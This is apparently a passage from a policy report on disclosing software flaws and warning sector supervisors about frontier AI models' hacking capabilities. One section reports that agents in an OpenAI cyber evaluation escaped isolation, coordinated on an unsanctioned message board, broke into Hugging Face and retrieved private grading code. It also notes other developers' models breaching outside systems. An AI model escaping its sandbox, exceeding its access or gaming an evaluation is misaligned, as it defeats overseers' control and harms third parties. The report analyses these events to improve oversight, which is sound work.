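Project Zero consulted the vendors it reports to most, and they opposed an immediate cut to its deadline. They mainly worried that the team would publish flaws while vendors were still learning to work faster. They also said that a very short deadline could lead vendors to fix minor flaws before worse ones that other people had reported, and that vendors who couldn't meet it might stop trying. Hospitals might also stop trying if a supervisor set patching deadlines they couldn't meet.

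### When the law sends flaws to the state

The deadlines of CERT/CC and Project Zero are voluntary, but some governments have made reporting a legal duty. In the European Union, the reporting rules of the Cyber Resilience Act began to apply on 11 September 2026. They cover makers of hardware and software, who must report any flaw in their products that they know attackers are exploiting:

- within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, an early warning
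- within 72 hours, a fuller notification that describes the flaw and any countermeasures
- within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available, a final report.

The reports go through one platform to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to a national incident-response team. That team normally passes them to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold, but it may hold them back for security reasons, such as an embargo. The maker must also inform affected users, but the law sets no deadline in hours for this. Bank supervisors don't receive the reports directly. The Act exempts medical devices, which have their own rules.

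Dozens of security experts objected to the 24-hour rule in an October 2023 open letter. They feared that it would give many government agencies a running list of software with unpatched flaws, which spies would want to steal and the agencies themselves might want to use. The power to hold reports back partly addresses this objection. The Act also excludes flaws that nobody has yet exploited, which makes the list much shorter.

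China's rule goes further. Since 1 September 2021, makers of network products have had two days to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, whether or not anyone has exploited it. People who find a flaw generally may not publish it before a patch exists, or share it while it is undisclosed with any foreign organisation except the product's maker. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months after the company did not promptly tell it about a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging program. An Alibaba Cloud engineer had reported the flaw to the American foundation that maintains Log4j.

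Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, in a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, traced how the vulnerability reports the ministry receives reach bodies tied to China's intelligence service. Microsoft had suggested in 2022 that the rule might explain why Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days. The increase is circumstantial evidence, since the hackers could have found or bought the flaws themselves.

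The United States has also lost control of a secret flaw. Its National Security Agency reportedly used a flaw in Windows for more than five years before telling Microsoft, which issued a patch in March 2017. A group called the Shadow Brokers published the agency's attack code in April, and the WannaCry worm used it in May, disrupting about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. A supervisor that collects details of unrepaired flaws takes on the same risk with much weaker defences than the agency's. It can usually do its job with less information, such as the product's name, how urgent the problem is and the steps a firm should take.

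### Who heard first in 2008, 2014 and 2018

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as a bank's web address into the numbers that computers use. In early 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way to feed false answers to DNS servers, which could send a bank's customers to a fake site. A server accepted an answer only if it carried the same transaction number as the question, one of 65,536 possibilities. Previously, an attacker who guessed wrong had to wait, often for hours, because the server stored the right answer. Kaminsky avoided the wait by asking for one made-up name after another under the same address, each of which allowed new guesses.

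Sixteen engineers met at Microsoft's headquarters on 31 March to agree on a repair. They chose to send each question from a random port. This gave the attacker a second number to guess and raised the number of combinations to as many as four billion. Port randomisation was an old idea, so the patch also helped to keep the new trick secret. On 8 July, 99 days after the meeting, Microsoft, Cisco, the makers of the most popular DNS server and others released their patches together.

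Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate about the flaw until he gave a talk on 6 August. One of them published a good guess on 21 July, a security firm posted the details by mistake, and working attack code was public two days later. The small group had kept the flaw secret for over three months, but the details came out 13 days after the public learned that it existed. Operators who had planned to take until the talk to patch had less time than they expected.

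Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free library that encrypted much of the web's traffic. It let attackers read pieces of a server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys. Neel Mehta of Google reported the flaw to the OpenSSL team on 1 April 2014. Codenomicon, a Finnish company, found it independently within days and told Finland's national cybersecurity centre. The OpenSSL team decided that a second discovery made a leak more likely, so it disclosed the flaw on 7 April, two days earlier than planned.

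By then Google had repaired its own servers, and Cloudflare, Akamai and Facebook also knew about the flaw. Ben Grubb's timeline for *The Sydney Morning Herald* lists Amazon's cloud business, Yahoo, Cisco and Juniper among those who learned of it when the public did. There was a case for telling Cloudflare and Akamai early, because they protect many other companies' sites. But nobody had published criteria for early notice, and it seems to have depended largely on personal contacts.

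Public bodies and hospitals suffered some of the harm from the delay. Canada's tax agency shut its online services, but only after someone had taken the social insurance numbers of about 900 people. The American hospital chain Community Health Systems lost the records of 4.5 million patients that year, and the security firm TrustedSec traced the break-in to Heartbleed in a Juniper device. Warning Juniper earlier might have helped, but the thieves could also have got in because the hospital chain was slow to install the fix.

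Meltdown and Spectre were processor design flaws that let one program read memory belonging to another. Project Zero reported them to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Its 90-day deadline would have passed on 30 August, but the team extended it to January because the repair involved chips, operating systems and cloud services. Silvanovich still names the two flaws as a justified exception to the deadline. Outsiders noticed odd changes to Linux's public code, and *The Register* published a story on 2 January 2018. The companies disclosed the flaws the next day, six days earlier than planned and 216 days after the first report.

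Intel later told Congress that it had not informed US-CERT, the government's cyber response team at the time, because it knew of no attacks. CERT/CC also learned of the flaws only when the public did. It first advised people to replace their processors, which almost nobody could do, and soon changed its advice to installing updates. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Intel had meanwhile told some large customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba. Today, a Chinese manufacturer that learned of such a flaw in its products would have two days to tell its government. By not telling the official coordinators, Intel kept the number of people who knew smaller, but left the coordinators unable to give good advice when everyone asked for it.

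### The PHP embargo of 2026

The companies repairing two flaws in PHP did involve governments. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a coalition of maintainers, researchers and security providers that worked on the flaws for two months. Calif had found one of them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the security firm Wiz found both independently. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the coalition told CISA, two White House bodies and international partners before publication. It lists no sector supervisor, though CISA may have passed the warning on.

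The embargo broke down in its last days. Rumours reached social media, and Calif published a video of its attack by mistake. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* describes another person who leaked the news without knowing it was restricted. The PHP Foundation brought publication forward by a day, to 21 October. Hours before publication, the distributor Chainguard, which had received the patch in advance, shipped the fix to its customers. Any attacker could then study the fix while most PHP users were still waiting for it.

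Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of attacks justified the early release. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replies that those reports don't hold up. The Foundation found no working exploit among the code then in circulation, but InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an exploitation attempt four days before the patches. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the start of mass activity to shortly after the patches. So someone may well have known about the vulnerability before the early release. Even if someone did, Chainguard could have asked the maintainers to release the patches to everyone. By acting alone, it protected its own customers and put other users at greater risk.

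Many operators spent release day finding out whether they ran PHP. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. Cisco's security unit estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get a patch, because the PHP project no longer updates older versions. Warning regulated firms a week earlier would have risked leaking the vulnerability. A supervisor that had already required its firms to list their software would have saved them most of that day without that risk.

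### How AI developers report what their models find

Anthropic and OpenAI now report flaws on a scale the old process never had to handle. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets the rules for reports made from 1 January 2027. Maintainers will have 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, down from 90, and may get 14 more if they are making progress. The target is seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. If a maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. It generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, keeping the kind of pause that Project Zero gave up. It also agrees separate timetables for software that is hard to update, including critical infrastructure.

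OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) has no fixed deadlines. OpenAI usually publishes only with the vendor's consent, but it may publish without consent if attackers are using the flaw or the vendor won't act. It may also tell CISA or similar bodies. This puts less pressure on volunteers, but a slow vendor can't tell when OpenAI will decide to publish, so the policy probably does less to prevent a delay like PHP's.

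Disclosure deadlines do little good if nobody has time to fix the flaws. By 2 November 2026 Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. Some of the reports were recent, and patches always lag, but the models had also produced nearly 38,000 candidate flaws, which were queued for human checking. VulnCheck, a security company, had earlier complained that ten of Anthropic's findings had passed the 90-day limit without publication. Anthropic has since admitted that serious flaws are overdue and given their maintainers 30 more days. The extension may have been kind to overworked maintainers, but vendors learn from it that deadlines can be extended.

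Supervisors could borrow the criteria in OpenAI's plan for future cases like PHP. Under the plan, who learns of a vulnerability early depends on whether an organisation protects others, how long it needs to act, and whether it can keep a secret. The people who handled Heartbleed had no such list. The plan also calls for comparable organisations to get the same treatment and for the software's maintainers to make the final decision.

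### A capability is harder to disclose than a flaw

The rules for disclosing software flaws only partly suit a dangerous new model. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* describes a limited version of them, in which developers tell one another about serious risks in their models and how to reduce them. This works well for a trick that gets past a model's safeguards, because the developer can block the trick. It works less well for a model's skill at writing exploits, which the developer can't block in the same way.

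An embargo on a software flaw can end when the software's owner has a patch ready, but an embargo on an AI model has no such natural end. The model's developer can delay release, restrict access or add safeguards, but it can't remove the same skill from rival models, and no patch exists for the skill itself. Thousands of banks, hospitals and water companies have to change how they work instead, and those changes have no single completion date.

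A software flaw also affects specific versions of a product, so a firm with a good inventory can find out in an hour whether it is affected. A model that writes exploits for every major operating system affects nearly everyone, so a warning about it can't give firms a list of products to check. It has to describe what attackers will be able to do, and how fast and cheaply they can do it.

The closest equivalent to someone else rediscovering a software flaw is a rival developer matching a new model. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview within 25 days of Mythos Preview's announcement, so a 90-day embargo on the news would have lasted longer than the lead it was meant to protect. Withholding news of a flaw at least gives the vendor time to fix it permanently, but delaying a model doesn't help defenders unless somebody tells them to start work.

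Project Zero's deadline limits how long a vendor can leave a flaw unfixed, and the threat of publication enforces it. But publishing news of an AI model's capability doesn't force anyone to repair it. The developer chooses the release date and earns money from the release, so it may welcome the publicity. A supervisor therefore needs a minimum period of warning before release, and a date after which it may tell its firms about the capability regardless of what the developer does. Both should be set in advance, because a developer will always have a reason to make an exception for the model it is about to release.

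A named coordinator is at least as useful for models as for flaws. In 2018 the official coordinators knew nothing about the flaws and gave bad advice, and a bank supervisor who learned about a model from the newspapers would do no better. The coordinator also needs secure funding. The CVE programme was at risk of losing its funding in 2025, and *Policy Pulse* (2026) describes a proposed amendment to the US defence bill that would give the programme a permanent legal basis within CISA.

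The principle of equal treatment also applies to warnings about new AI models. In finance it matters for more than fairness, because a bank that hears of a new model weeks before its competitors can protect itself first and might trade on the news. Supervisors can treat firms equally without telling them all on the same day, since a hospital that needs two months to change a system has a better claim to early warning than a bank that needs a week. Large banks tend to have the best contacts, so without written criteria they would probably hear before the hospital.

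Small embargo groups are worth copying for only some of the information about a new model. Attackers can use a leaked software flaw right away. News that a developer has a model that is good at hacking doesn't give attackers the model, although it may encourage rivals to build one. Details of the flaws the model has found and of how to get past its safeguards need to stay within a small group, but a warning that the model exists can go to many more people.

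Project Zero has tried a similar split. *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (Schneier, 2025) describes how, in July 2025, the team began publishing the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the date the deadline would expire within a week of each report. Schneier had mixed feelings about the change. The DNS case gives a reason to worry, since researchers who knew only that a flaw existed found it in 13 days. A notice that a stronger model will arrive by a certain date gives attackers much less to search for. A supervisor could send such a notice to every firm it oversees and share the test results only with the few people who need them.

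## Telling supervisors before a model is released

Advance notice is information about a model's cyber capability that an authority receives before the model is released. Its usefulness depends on who sends it, who receives it, what it contains, when it arrives and what the recipient may do with it. For example, a bank supervisor that learns of a model thirty days early but may not mention it to anyone outside the agency can prepare only its own staff. If it may question its banks, it can also find out how long each of them takes to install a patch.

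In April 2026 a few American officials got advance notice informally. Anthropic consulted CISA and briefed senior federal officials on Mythos Preview before announcing it, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*. The Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve told the heads of five large banks about the model at a meeting on 7 April, the day of the announcement. The meeting left no written record. Most other supervisors learned of the model from the news. The United States has since set up a procedure for advance notice, but did not design it for supervisors.

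### Executive Order 14409

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, tells the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. A model that crosses a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting CISA, the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser.

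The same agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The framework lets a developer ask whether a model still in development is likely to qualify, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help the government choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offers two days also complies. The period ends when the developer releases the model to the other trusted partners, which may be well before public release, although press reports often describe it as the 30 days before public release. According to BGR Group (2026), a lobbying firm, a draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14.

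The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licences or permits for new models. This limits only what officials can do under that section, and another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws.

The Treasury, whose Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, is the only sector supervisor with a named role. The order does not mention the Federal Reserve, the NCUA, or the agencies responsible for medical devices, electricity and water, though it allows for coordination with "other agencies, as appropriate". Elsewhere it tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. But it lets officials share the test results only with "AI developers and researchers", so a supervisor that wants the results has to rely on the words "as appropriate".

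### How the review has worked since June

The government intervened in releases before the framework existed. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the Commerce Department put export controls on Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. This effectively took both models off the market until Anthropic strengthened their security. On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying the government had asked for this. The government cleared a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released it to the public the next day. Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model ahead of release in July (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The White House was also pressing Meta to submit its models (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*).

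The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a review is voluntary in name only when companies have just seen a rival lose its product. The think tank is a firm critic of the administration, but the dates support this argument. They also show that review can create time, since GPT-5.6 spent 13 days with selected partners before its general release. A supervisor could have used those days if someone had told it what the model could do.

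The White House finished the framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended a briefing on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework excludes open models and covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the review, developers must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access and log who uses it. Officials from several offices, which the report does not name, take part. The administration also encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form.

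A month later, one source told Axios that the government's definition of a covered model amounted to telling developers "you know what I mean". The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed who has access to it among the questions that nobody outside could answer. So a sector supervisor may have been given a role in private, but there is no public sign of one.

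Supervisors might have turned to CAISI, the American testing body, instead. It already had agreements to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and in May it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). However, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they put the order into effect. CAISI still published its assessment of Kimi K3 with its British counterpart.

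### What Europe and California require

The European Union and California require some reporting. The EU's AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. A code of practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply, adds the details. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

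| Rule | What the developer reports | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | That a model meets the systemic-risk condition | European Commission | Within two weeks of meeting it, or of knowing that the model will |
| EU code of practice | A report on the model's risks, including cyber offence | The Commission's AI Office | Normally by the time the model goes on the market |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
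| SB 53 | A public report on a new model | Everyone | Before or at release |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| SB 53 | A summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | The same office | Normally every three months |
| Executive Order 14409 | Access to the model itself | Federal government | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get it, if the developer agrees |

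The EU's two-week notification can arrive earliest, because a developer often knows before training ends how much computing power it will use. But the notification contains little about hacking. The code's risk report covers hacking but may arrive on the day of release, too late to serve as advance notice. California's public report may also arrive that late.

Thresholds based on computing power also miss some models. Tech Policy Press points out that further training can change what a model can do while using too little computing power to take it over the threshold, and that better algorithms need less computing power for the same result. It suggests using such a threshold as a first screen and then testing for dangerous abilities.

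None of these reports has to go to a bank or hospital supervisor. California's emergency office may pass incident reports to other agencies, but the law does not require it to. New York may do better because it is placing its new AI oversight office inside the state's financial regulator.

### Two proposals for a fuller system

Two years before Mythos Preview, Joe O'Brien and colleagues proposed a way to get the news to supervisors. Their *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) applies to AI the process for disclosing software flaws. "Dual-use" capabilities can serve both defence and attack. Anyone who finds evidence of a dangerous dual-use capability, usually the developer, reports it to a coordinator in the government. The coordinator picks out the reports that matter and sends them to "defenders", the agencies that can analyse the danger or act on it. Under the proposal,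 Congress would choose the coordinator and require developers of the largest models to report. The defenders would be organised in advance into working groups, each with a lead agency.

A bank supervisor would fit easily into such a working group, and would not have to wait for an official to decide, in the weeks before a launch, that its involvement was "appropriate". The plan's weak point is the coordinator's judgement, because someone who knows AI models well may not realise that a small improvement in a model's ability to attack old industrial equipment matters a great deal to a water company. The coordinator would need staff on loan from the sectors, or would have to pass on more reports than seem necessary.

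Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Developers of frontier models would have to assess their risks and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block training that was too risky. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his plan a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

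The evaluators would help most with advance notice, because they would see a model's abilities whether or not the company announced them. The waiting period would give them time to report. Congress would still have to decide which supervisors they report to and how soon. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulated company would shape the rules for its own benefit. That is a fair worry about any law that a leading developer drafts, since large companies can more easily afford to comply than small ones. It applies less to a duty to send a page of information, which costs very little.

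### Whether the developer knows in time

Advance notice is justified only if the developer knows about the capability before release, the supervisor can do something useful in the time it gets, the information stays secret until release, and acting early is better than waiting until the day of release.

The case of Mythos Preview supports the premise about what a developer knows before release. Anthropic's staff had the model from 24 February, 42 days before the announcement. Notice given 30 days before the announcement would have gone out on 8 March, after they had used the model for twelve days. By then they may have had a rough idea of its skill, though probably not the figures they published in April.

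A developer can also be wrong about its own model. Testers find new abilities when they give a model better tools or more time, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that there are no agreed methods for evaluating cyber capability. Testing nearly finished models, as the White House prefers, gives more accurate results but leaves less time to act on them. An early notice with a rough estimate, followed by a correction once the final model has been tested, would avoid some of this trade-off.

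### What a supervisor can do in a month

A supervisor would rarely get the whole 30 days. If the government spends T days testing the model and R days passing on the result, then of N days' notice the supervisor has

N − T − R

days left. Suppose testing takes 14 days and passing on the result takes three. These are invented figures, but they show what was at stake in the argument over the length of the review:

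| Access before release | Days left for the supervisor |
|---|---|
| 14 days, as some in the industry wanted | None |
| 30 days, as in the order | 13 |
| 90 days, as in the May draft | 73 |

If the model then spends another 13 days with selected partners, as GPT-5.6 did, the 30-day rule gives the supervisor 26 days before public release.

In 13 days a supervisor can update its list of emergency contacts, put staff on call, check which suppliers its firms share and collect their patching times. It can also ask a payment system to postpone a large upgrade planned for release week. It can't get a hospital to replace its scanners or a bank to rewrite its core software, even in 73 days. A month's notice therefore helps a supervisor prepare to respond but does little to help remove the weaknesses themselves.

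If a supervisor has no plan, its staff may also waste the 13 days arguing about who should read the notice.

### Keeping the secret

Supervisors have a poor record of protecting secrets. In April 2025 the OCC told Congress of a "major incident" in its email system. Hackers had read more than 150,000 emails involving at least 100 bank regulators and dating back to June 2023, according to SC Media. The OCC found that the emails included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition, and its acting head blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies". Four months earlier the Treasury had disclosed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had breached its network (Fortune, 2025).

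Some banks stopped trusting the usual channels for sending information to regulators. The Paypers reports that Bank of America was rerouting information to the OCC through channels it considered safer. Four financial industry groups complained to the Treasury secretary about a pattern of data security lapses at regulators (SIFMA, *Financial Groups Urge Administration to Address Pattern of Data Security Lapses*).

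On 16 July 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation responded with a joint statement. Banks can now tell examiners which documents they consider highly sensitive. Orrick's *Federal banking agencies coordinate handling of ‘highly sensitive’ exam materials* (2026) gives network diagrams and detailed results of test attacks as examples. Examiners may read such documents at the bank instead of copying them onto government computers. The agencies also promised to tell affected banks about a data breach as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours of discovering it unless the law prevents that, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026).

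A binding rule requires banks to tell their regulators of a serious breach within 36 hours. *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (Pape, 2026) points out that the regulators' promise to tell banks about breaches of the regulators' own systems allows twice as long and is made in a memo that nobody can enforce. The promise covers only banks, so a developer would need its own agreement to be told if its notice leaked from a regulator's computers.

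The same danger grows if one office collects everything. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that model details and threat data concentrated in federal systems could attract attackers. The risk of a leak also rises with the number of recipients. If each recipient independently has a one per cent chance of leaking a notice, the chance that it stays secret is about 90 per cent with ten recipients, 37 per cent with a hundred and almost zero with several thousand.

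The safest response is to leave the most sensitive details out of the notice, since a sector supervisor doesn't need them and a leak would then do little damage. A supervisor can also give the secret away through its behaviour. If every bank suddenly has to report its patching times by Friday, people will guess why. A supervisor that asks for these figures every quarter can do so before a release without attracting attention.

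### Who gains from hearing first

Anyone who reads a notice could profit by trading on it. If it reveals that a model breaks a widely used security product, shares in the product's maker may fall when the news comes out, and the AI developer's prospects may look better. Recipients should therefore be named on a written list and agree not to trade in the companies concerned until the information is public.

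Since 2023 American securities rules have required public companies to disclose material cyber risks. In the Yale Journal on Regulation, Ovais Rehman Shah argues that the bank chiefs who attended the April meeting left with information that might affect those disclosures, but with no document showing what they had heard. If one of the banks later suffers an attack, shareholders could claim that its board ignored a warning. Shah proposes that regulators set conditions for such meetings in advance, decide which institutions must attend, and send them a confidential written summary. Each institution would pass the summary to its board's risk committee and record what it did in response.

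Officials may prefer to leave no record, since lawyers can demand documents in court and a written warning limits what an agency can say later. Shah replies that the banks' lawyers will reconstruct the meeting anyway, without the agencies' help, and he seems right. Hackers could steal a written summary, but that is a reason to keep it short rather than to have none.

Early knowledge also favours those who already have good contacts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the American framework, while companies not invited to the August briefing did not know what the framework contained. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely left out and that a coalition from the left and right wants the White House to publish the framework. Critics quoted by Nolan (2026) fear that Washington is quietly deciding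 who gets a head start. The five banks whose chiefs attended the April meeting could begin work while a small credit union had only news reports.

There may be good security reasons to keep the tests secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to fail them. These reasons do not apply to the rules on who receives a notice and when, which a government could publish without revealing anything about a particular model.

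### Whether acting early is better

Advance notice of Mythos Preview would have helped supervisors less than the alarm in April suggests. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but did not release it to the public, so the announcement warned everyone outside the small group with access. A supervisor that started work that day had nine weeks before a stronger model became public. A month of private notice would have extended that to about thirteen.

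When a developer releases a model to the public on the day it is announced, a supervisor without advance notice has no time to prepare beyond whatever delay the model's safeguards provide. Advance notice is most valuable for broad releases, for models with weak safeguards and for abilities that no public model already has. It adds little when a new model only matches what the developer's rivals already sell.

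Firms can do some of the work without advance notice. A hospital that doesn't know what software it runs should find out now, whether or not OpenAI plans to release a model next month. Firms may put off such work if they expect a warning. Frequent warnings can also do harm. Several developers now release strong models every few months, and if a supervisor warns firms each time, they will stop listening or rush changes and cause outages.

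Even a well-prepared firm benefits from knowing a model's release date in advance. A bank can't keep its full security team on call all year, but it can for the two weeks after a release. This benefit is modest, so it justifies only a short notice to a few recipients, with no new duties for firms until there is evidence that those duties are needed.

### An open-weight model from abroad

The American framework would not have given supervisors any notice of Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, because it excludes open models and relies on developers wanting to stay on good terms with the US government. A source told Axios that "China doesn't care about that" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies in August they were considering whether to extend the framework to open-weight models, but a voluntary scheme would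 still depend on Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot AI, choosing to join.

The EU's duties apply to foreign developers that offer models in Europe, and open models with systemic risk are not exempt. Enforcing these duties against a company with no European office would be slow, and a fine would not remove model weights already copied to thousands of computers.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 11 days before the date it had promised for the weights, which gave the whole world a kind of notice. The testing institutes can use such a gap to examine a model through the developer's service. A supervisor should therefore arrange for its national testing body to send it the same page that a cooperative developer would have sent. When there is no gap, the notice will come after the release, but it is still worth sending because attackers also need time to learn what a new model can do.

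### A model that stays inside the company

A notice tied to release never arrives if the developer decides not to release the model. Under Executive Order 14409, the 30-day period ends on the date the developer plans to give the model to trusted partners. If the developer has no such plan, there is no date from which to count back, although it may still ask for a review of a model in development.

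An unreleased model can still put a bank at risk. Someone may steal the weights, an employee may misuse the model, or the model may attack an outside system while carrying out a task. The developer's rivals are also likely to build equally capable models within months, so an internal model is early evidence of the capabilities criminals will have later.

California's quarterly summaries of risks from internal use are the closest thing to advance notice of a release. But a model could be announced before the next summary is due, since Mythos Preview went from first internal use to public announcement in six weeks. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a commitment with the White House that includes independent audits and controls for monitoring what their models can do. Judging by the title of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding'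 safety commitments*, the commitment is not legally binding.

A better trigger would be a test result. Whatever the developer plans to do with a model, it would notify a coordinator when the model first passes an agreed level, such as taking over a hardened test network in half its attempts. The coordinator could tell supervisors only that a model has passed the level, without naming the company. Supervisors could plan almost as well without the name, and the information would be far less commercially sensitive.

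### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated. An investigation published in August by METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI said that on 19 July five agents used other agents' work to run commands on the company's own research computers and retrieve private grading code.

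No release took place, so a notice tied to a release would not have warned anyone. Anthropic later confirmed that its models had also broken into other companies' systems, on three occasions, and in August Meta became the third big developer to disclose such a breach.

Axios' *Scoop* (September 2026) reports that the White House framework has no process for telling the public about incidents of this kind, and that state laws do not capture what happened. Most categories in California's definition, for example, require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception markedly raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test meant to provoke it. A break-in that injures nobody can fall outside all of these categories. The EU code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches fits the event much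 better, although it is less clear how the code applies to a model that isn't yet on the market.

Regulated firms that download models from Hugging Face, or keep passwords and private code there, would have needed to check whether the agents had touched anything of theirs. If supervisors had received the news, they could have told those firms on the first day that they needed to check.

Incidents therefore need their own notice, triggered when a developer's model enters a computer system that the developer neither owns nor has permission to test. The trigger should be simple because definitions can take years to settle. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the United States passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure in 2022 and still hasn't settled which incidents must be reported. Banks have 36 hours to tell their regulators about a serious breach,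 and there seems to be little reason to give AI developers longer.

### A one-page notice

A notice should fit on one page, so that the person on duty at a water regulator can read and act on it without knowing much about AI. It should leave out unpatched flaws, attack code and ways around the model's safeguards. The right-hand column shows what Anthropic could have sent to bank supervisors about Mythos Preview, using facts it published in April. The instructions and review date are invented.

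| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Sender and contact | Anthropic, with the name and number of someone who can answer at any hour |
| Model and release plan | Mythos Preview; about 50 organisations from 7 April; no general release planned |
| What has changed | Built working exploits for Firefox flaws 181 times in a test where the previous model managed two |
| Speed and skill needed | Staff without security training asked for a remote attack in the evening and had one by morning |
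| What it failed to do | Turn a flaw in the software that separates cloud customers into a working exploit |
| Quality of the evidence | Developer's own tests; the browser test left out the sandbox |
| Who could misuse it | Only vetted organisations have access; rivals may match it within months |
| Software most affected | Major operating systems and web browsers |
| What supervisors should do now | Collect patching times for this software; arrange staff cover from 7 April |
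| Permitted use | Share with named deputies; put routine questions to firms; do not trade on it or forward it |
| End of secrecy | 7 April, or at once if the news leaks |
| Next update | 21 April, or within 36 hours if someone steals the model or it enters an outside system |

If the developer postpones the release, the date when secrecy ends should stay the same unless the supervisor agrees to move it. Otherwise the supervisor might have to withhold a warning for months while the developer decides when to release, and a rival's model could reach attackers first.

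## Early access for defenders and the handling of what they find

Early access lets selected defenders use a model before, or instead of, its general release, whereas with advance notice an authority only learns that the model is coming. A bank with access can start searching its own payment software for flaws the same day. In April 2026 JPMorgan Chase had this access, while most bank supervisors had neither access nor advance notice.

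A bank that searches its software for flaws also ends up with a list of unrepaired ones. Somebody has to check each flaw, report it to whoever can fix it, and keep the list away from thieves. In 2026 this work took far longer than finding the flaws.

### Glasswing and tiered access

Project Glasswing began on 7 April with eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the security firm CrowdStrike, the Linux Foundation and one bank, JPMorgan Chase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Partners could use the credits to write patches as well as to find flaws. The volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source software got a small part of the money.

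On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries, to Project Glasswing. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first, and a successful attack on its code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new members included power, water and healthcare organisations and many software vendors. The announcement did not spell out the security requirements, so a hospital that wanted to join could not tell from it how to qualify. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* reported that the company also gave no details of who the new members were.

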